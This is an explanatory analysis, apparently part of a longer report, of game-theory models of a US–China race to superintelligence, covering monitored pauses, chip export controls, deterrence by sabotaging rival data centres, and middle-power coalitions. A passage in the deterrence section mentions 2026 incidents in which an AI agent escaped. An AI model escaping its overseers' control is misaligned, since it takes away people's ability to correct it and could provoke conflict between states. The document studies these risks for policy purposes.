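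An agreement is also harder to sustain when AGI seems close. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round and earn smaller returns before AGI arrives. With the danger set at 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint can still be stable if it earns more than racing in those rounds. The extra return has to be only about 0.1 if each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, but 1 if the chance is 50%. In practice these early returns probably favour racing, because companies with better models attract more customers.

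### How dangerous the race has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when a race to superintelligence becomes a stag hunt. The chance of catastrophe has to exceed W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. The chance has to exceed 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

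This rule leaves out how bad it is to lose the race, because it covers only a country whose rival is holding back. But how bad losing is does affect how much the countries must trust each other. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a country would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 20%, it would need to be about 44% sure, and more than that if losing were worse. So an agreement that is barely possible in theory may require more trust than any inspection could provide.

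This gives some support to the opposing view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his 2024 essay, which argued that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, and that breakout would be "too easy" for an agreement to be stable. If he is right about the consequences of losing, proving that the race is a stag hunt does little to help the two sides cooperate.

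Countries also rarely have equal capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one side to have a lead and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a winner-take-all prize, and both are fairly sure that the more capable side will win. By the paper's formulas, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each stops even if the other races. With twice as much uncertainty about who would win, these limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

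A clear lead creates a fourth possibility, in which the leader is far enough ahead to stop but the follower races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. That would be uncomfortable for the United States, whose officials already worry that restraint would let China overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a halt could be in each country's own interest, and that growing concern among experts and the public makes this more likely. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. Its model also understates what countries would give up by halting. In the model, countries that halt face no risk of catastrophe and one of them still wins the prize safely, whereas under a real halt it might be decades before anyone did.

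### What rivals should know about each other

Inspections give each side more information about the other, but the best-known early model of an AI race suggests that this is not clearly a benefit. The model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives each team a skill level and lets it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

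Suppose two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster, and each has a skill level between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is about 33%, and if each knows both, it is about 42%. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to think that slightly less safety would win the race, but a leader that sees a strong rival just behind will give up safety to stay ahead. With five teams, the risk is at least 60% in all three cases.

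In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, letting every team see everyone's skill can be safer than letting each see only its own.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach almost the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. They model two companies that can change their development speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the more capable company gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies race if this risk is low, but if it is high, self-interest leads the front-runner to pause so that safety research can catch up, even without a law. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Hiding internal models for a time weakens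 restraint because it lets a company build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

The two results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does later. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond, as can the parties to an agreement, who each keep to it while the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore the better guide for a treaty. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports their result with a model in which companies facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they cannot properly observe whether their rivals have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. The 2013 model's warning still applies where there is no agreement, since a public ranking of who is closest to superintelligence could encourage everyone near the top to take more risks.

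### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two countries could keep an agreement that both wanted. His main example comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

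He starts with a leader that pauses alone. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example from published methods. What it learns each month depends on the size of the gap. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to learn, and its progress slows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

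ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of this learning to its own research when the leader stops. If learning is four times as large, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up. He did not measure the 81%. He took the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards.

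A leader could therefore pause for about a year without being overtaken. For a longer pause, both countries have to stop, and each is then tempted to start again in secret. Gan gives the outcomes these values for each country:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

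This is a prisoner's dilemma, so only monitoring can hold the agreement together. If inspectors catch a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Monitoring therefore has to be intense enough to make cheating a bad bet, but cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. When the countries have equal stakes, both conditions hold if

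ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / η

where w is the time in which a country can still respond to a secret advance, in months, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that either country will pay for. Gan sets η at 27, which means that each country needs at least 6.89 months to respond.

At the start of the pause, the leader is 12 months ahead of the follower. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is then enough to deter cheating, because a cheat that is caught loses so much. But if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its survival would probably want better odds, and would have to pay for more monitoring to get them.

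The time to respond shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves, because Gan assumes that both keep adding chips and that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats after a year has four times as many chips as one that cheats on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls below the 6.89-month limit at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

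| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check this | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | It cannot start |

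The third date, month 31.8, is the result of cheaper monitoring alone. Gan's abstract lists it with the first two, so a reader could wrongly take it to include the safety research. The agreement does not break down at month 31.8. By then, a party that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends.

The paper is a preprint, and Gan acknowledges that its calibration is illustrative, so none of these dates is a forecast. They also depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe if both countries race, which the main example puts at 40%. The scenario behind that example implies about 80%, and at that level the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not believable. If the risk is 28% instead, the agreement lasts barely longer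 than its first day. More danger can also weaken the threat that holds the agreement together in this model, whereas in the simpler models it always helps cooperation.

The general point, that a pause gets harder to enforce over time if both sides can keep buying chips, is more convincing than the dates. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, the time to respond would stop shrinking in this model. This supports including chips in a treaty from the beginning, as the MIRI draft does.

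### How the two governments have behaved

The Chinese and US governments both say they want to lead in AI. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. That summer it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy better chips in return for a share of the revenue. American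 policy seems to reflect commercial pressure as well as a wish to stay ahead.

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation is one form of the learning that gives Gan's follower most of its early progress. In his example, halving that learning adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while slowing its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Chip restrictions mainly slow the follower's own research. The two cuts differ in size, however, and a 10% cut in either the learning or the research speed adds about 0.6 months.

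These measures might help an agreement by giving the leader more time to respond, but they could also give China less reason to keep it. Gan's main example assumes that each country would end up with half the control if both raced. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last month in which an agreement would be workable would fall from 18.9 to 10.8.

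In June 2026 the United States extended its export controls to AI models, and Anthropic had to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension shows that Washington can treat a model as a strategic good, like a chip. It also gave customers in friendly countries a reason to doubt they could rely on American AI.

Distrustful countries race in both games, so this conduct does not show which one the two countries are in. Their statements are slightly more informative. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he describes a prize so large that a country should race whatever its rival does. Xi has warned publicly about losing control of AI, which fits a stag hunt better. Some American AI executives accept that they may need to slow down but do not want to go first. So far neither government has offered to stop if the other does.

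### Whether either government could accept enforceable terms

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, thinks enforceable agreements are currently "politically untenable" for both the United States and China. The United States is home to most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot let outsiders see its confidential model weights and training methods. Chatham House expects a durable system to emerge, if at all, only after a crisis that makes inaction worse than coordination.

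The argument about the United States is weaker than it looks. American law can restrain OpenAI but cannot prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, so a president who feared one would have a reason to accept limits on American companies in return for limits on Chinese ones. Trump does not appear to fear it enough, but that is particular to his administration and could change.

For China, much depends on what inspectors need to see, since counting chips would not expose any model's weights. Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty limited to superintelligence would be easier to verify than one on AI in general. Civilian and military uses of ordinary AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, but the largest training projects stand out, and a country could keep them in separate buildings from its military systems. They acknowledge that this approach would fail if developers could train superintelligence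 on smaller or scattered clusters.

Governments have also changed their minds about inspection. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for four decades of the Cold War, then accepted them under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Because the shift took so long and followed a change of leader, the precedent gives more reason to hope for the long term than for the next two years.

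Chatham House is probably right about the present. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the harm a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. If including that harm doubled the monitoring cost for either government, the governments in his main example would not reach an agreement. Inspection methods that reveal less would reduce the harm.

### Deterrence by sabotage

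In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers can already deter one another without a treaty. A country that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI could sabotage the project. It might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, no country would try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

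Deterrence is attractive because it requires no signed agreement and little goodwill. To make it more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that governments explain in advance which projects would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and let others inspect them.

The main criticism is that a country might not know when to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else and the victim can retaliate afterwards. To stop a superintelligence, a country would have to strike before the system existed, with the same risk of hitting the wrong data centre as under the MIRI draft. If the country waited for proof, it might act too late.

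Sabotage may also only delay a determined country. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme. An AI developer with copies of its model in several places could recover faster.

The incidents of 2026 add another problem, because countries that expect secret attacks on their data centres could easily mistake an escaped agent for one. Deterrence would therefore make the US–China incident channel more necessary. It might discourage a country from openly rushing to build superintelligence, but each side would still need to know what the other is doing.

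### Coalitions of middle powers

The other option is for middle powers, countries with advanced industries but few frontier models, to act together. They have leverage through the supply of chips. South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory used in AI chips, could join the Netherlands and Japan in withholding supplies from projects that ignored agreed safety rules.

China has shown that a country can use its control of a vital supply to win concessions from a superpower. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Three weeks later it suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States suspended one of its own export rules.

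The Netherlands, a middle power, fared very differently that autumn. Its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, because it feared that the company would move technology abroad. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Members of a coalition could share such losses, but each would be tempted to let the others bear them. They would also need American consent for some of their plans, because machines like ASML's contain American parts and Washington claims the right to control their export.

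Chatham House's main objection is that middle powers do not want this confrontation. Fear of losing access to the best models has made them less willing to regulate. The June suspension could push them to build alternatives or to stay on good terms with Washington.

Building their own frontier models would add competitors, and in the 2013 model more teams usually meant more danger. Roussel and colleagues also expect that a halt would be harder to sustain with more players.

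Middle powers could be more useful as inspectors. The United States and China each have reason to fear that the other's inspectors would steal secrets, but might object less to inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland. Sweden played a similar role in nuclear arms control. From 1976 a Swedish chairman led an international group of scientists that worked out how a network of seismic stations could detect secret nuclear tests. Governments drew on its work for the test-ban treaty they adopted in 1996. The treaty has never formally taken effect, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.
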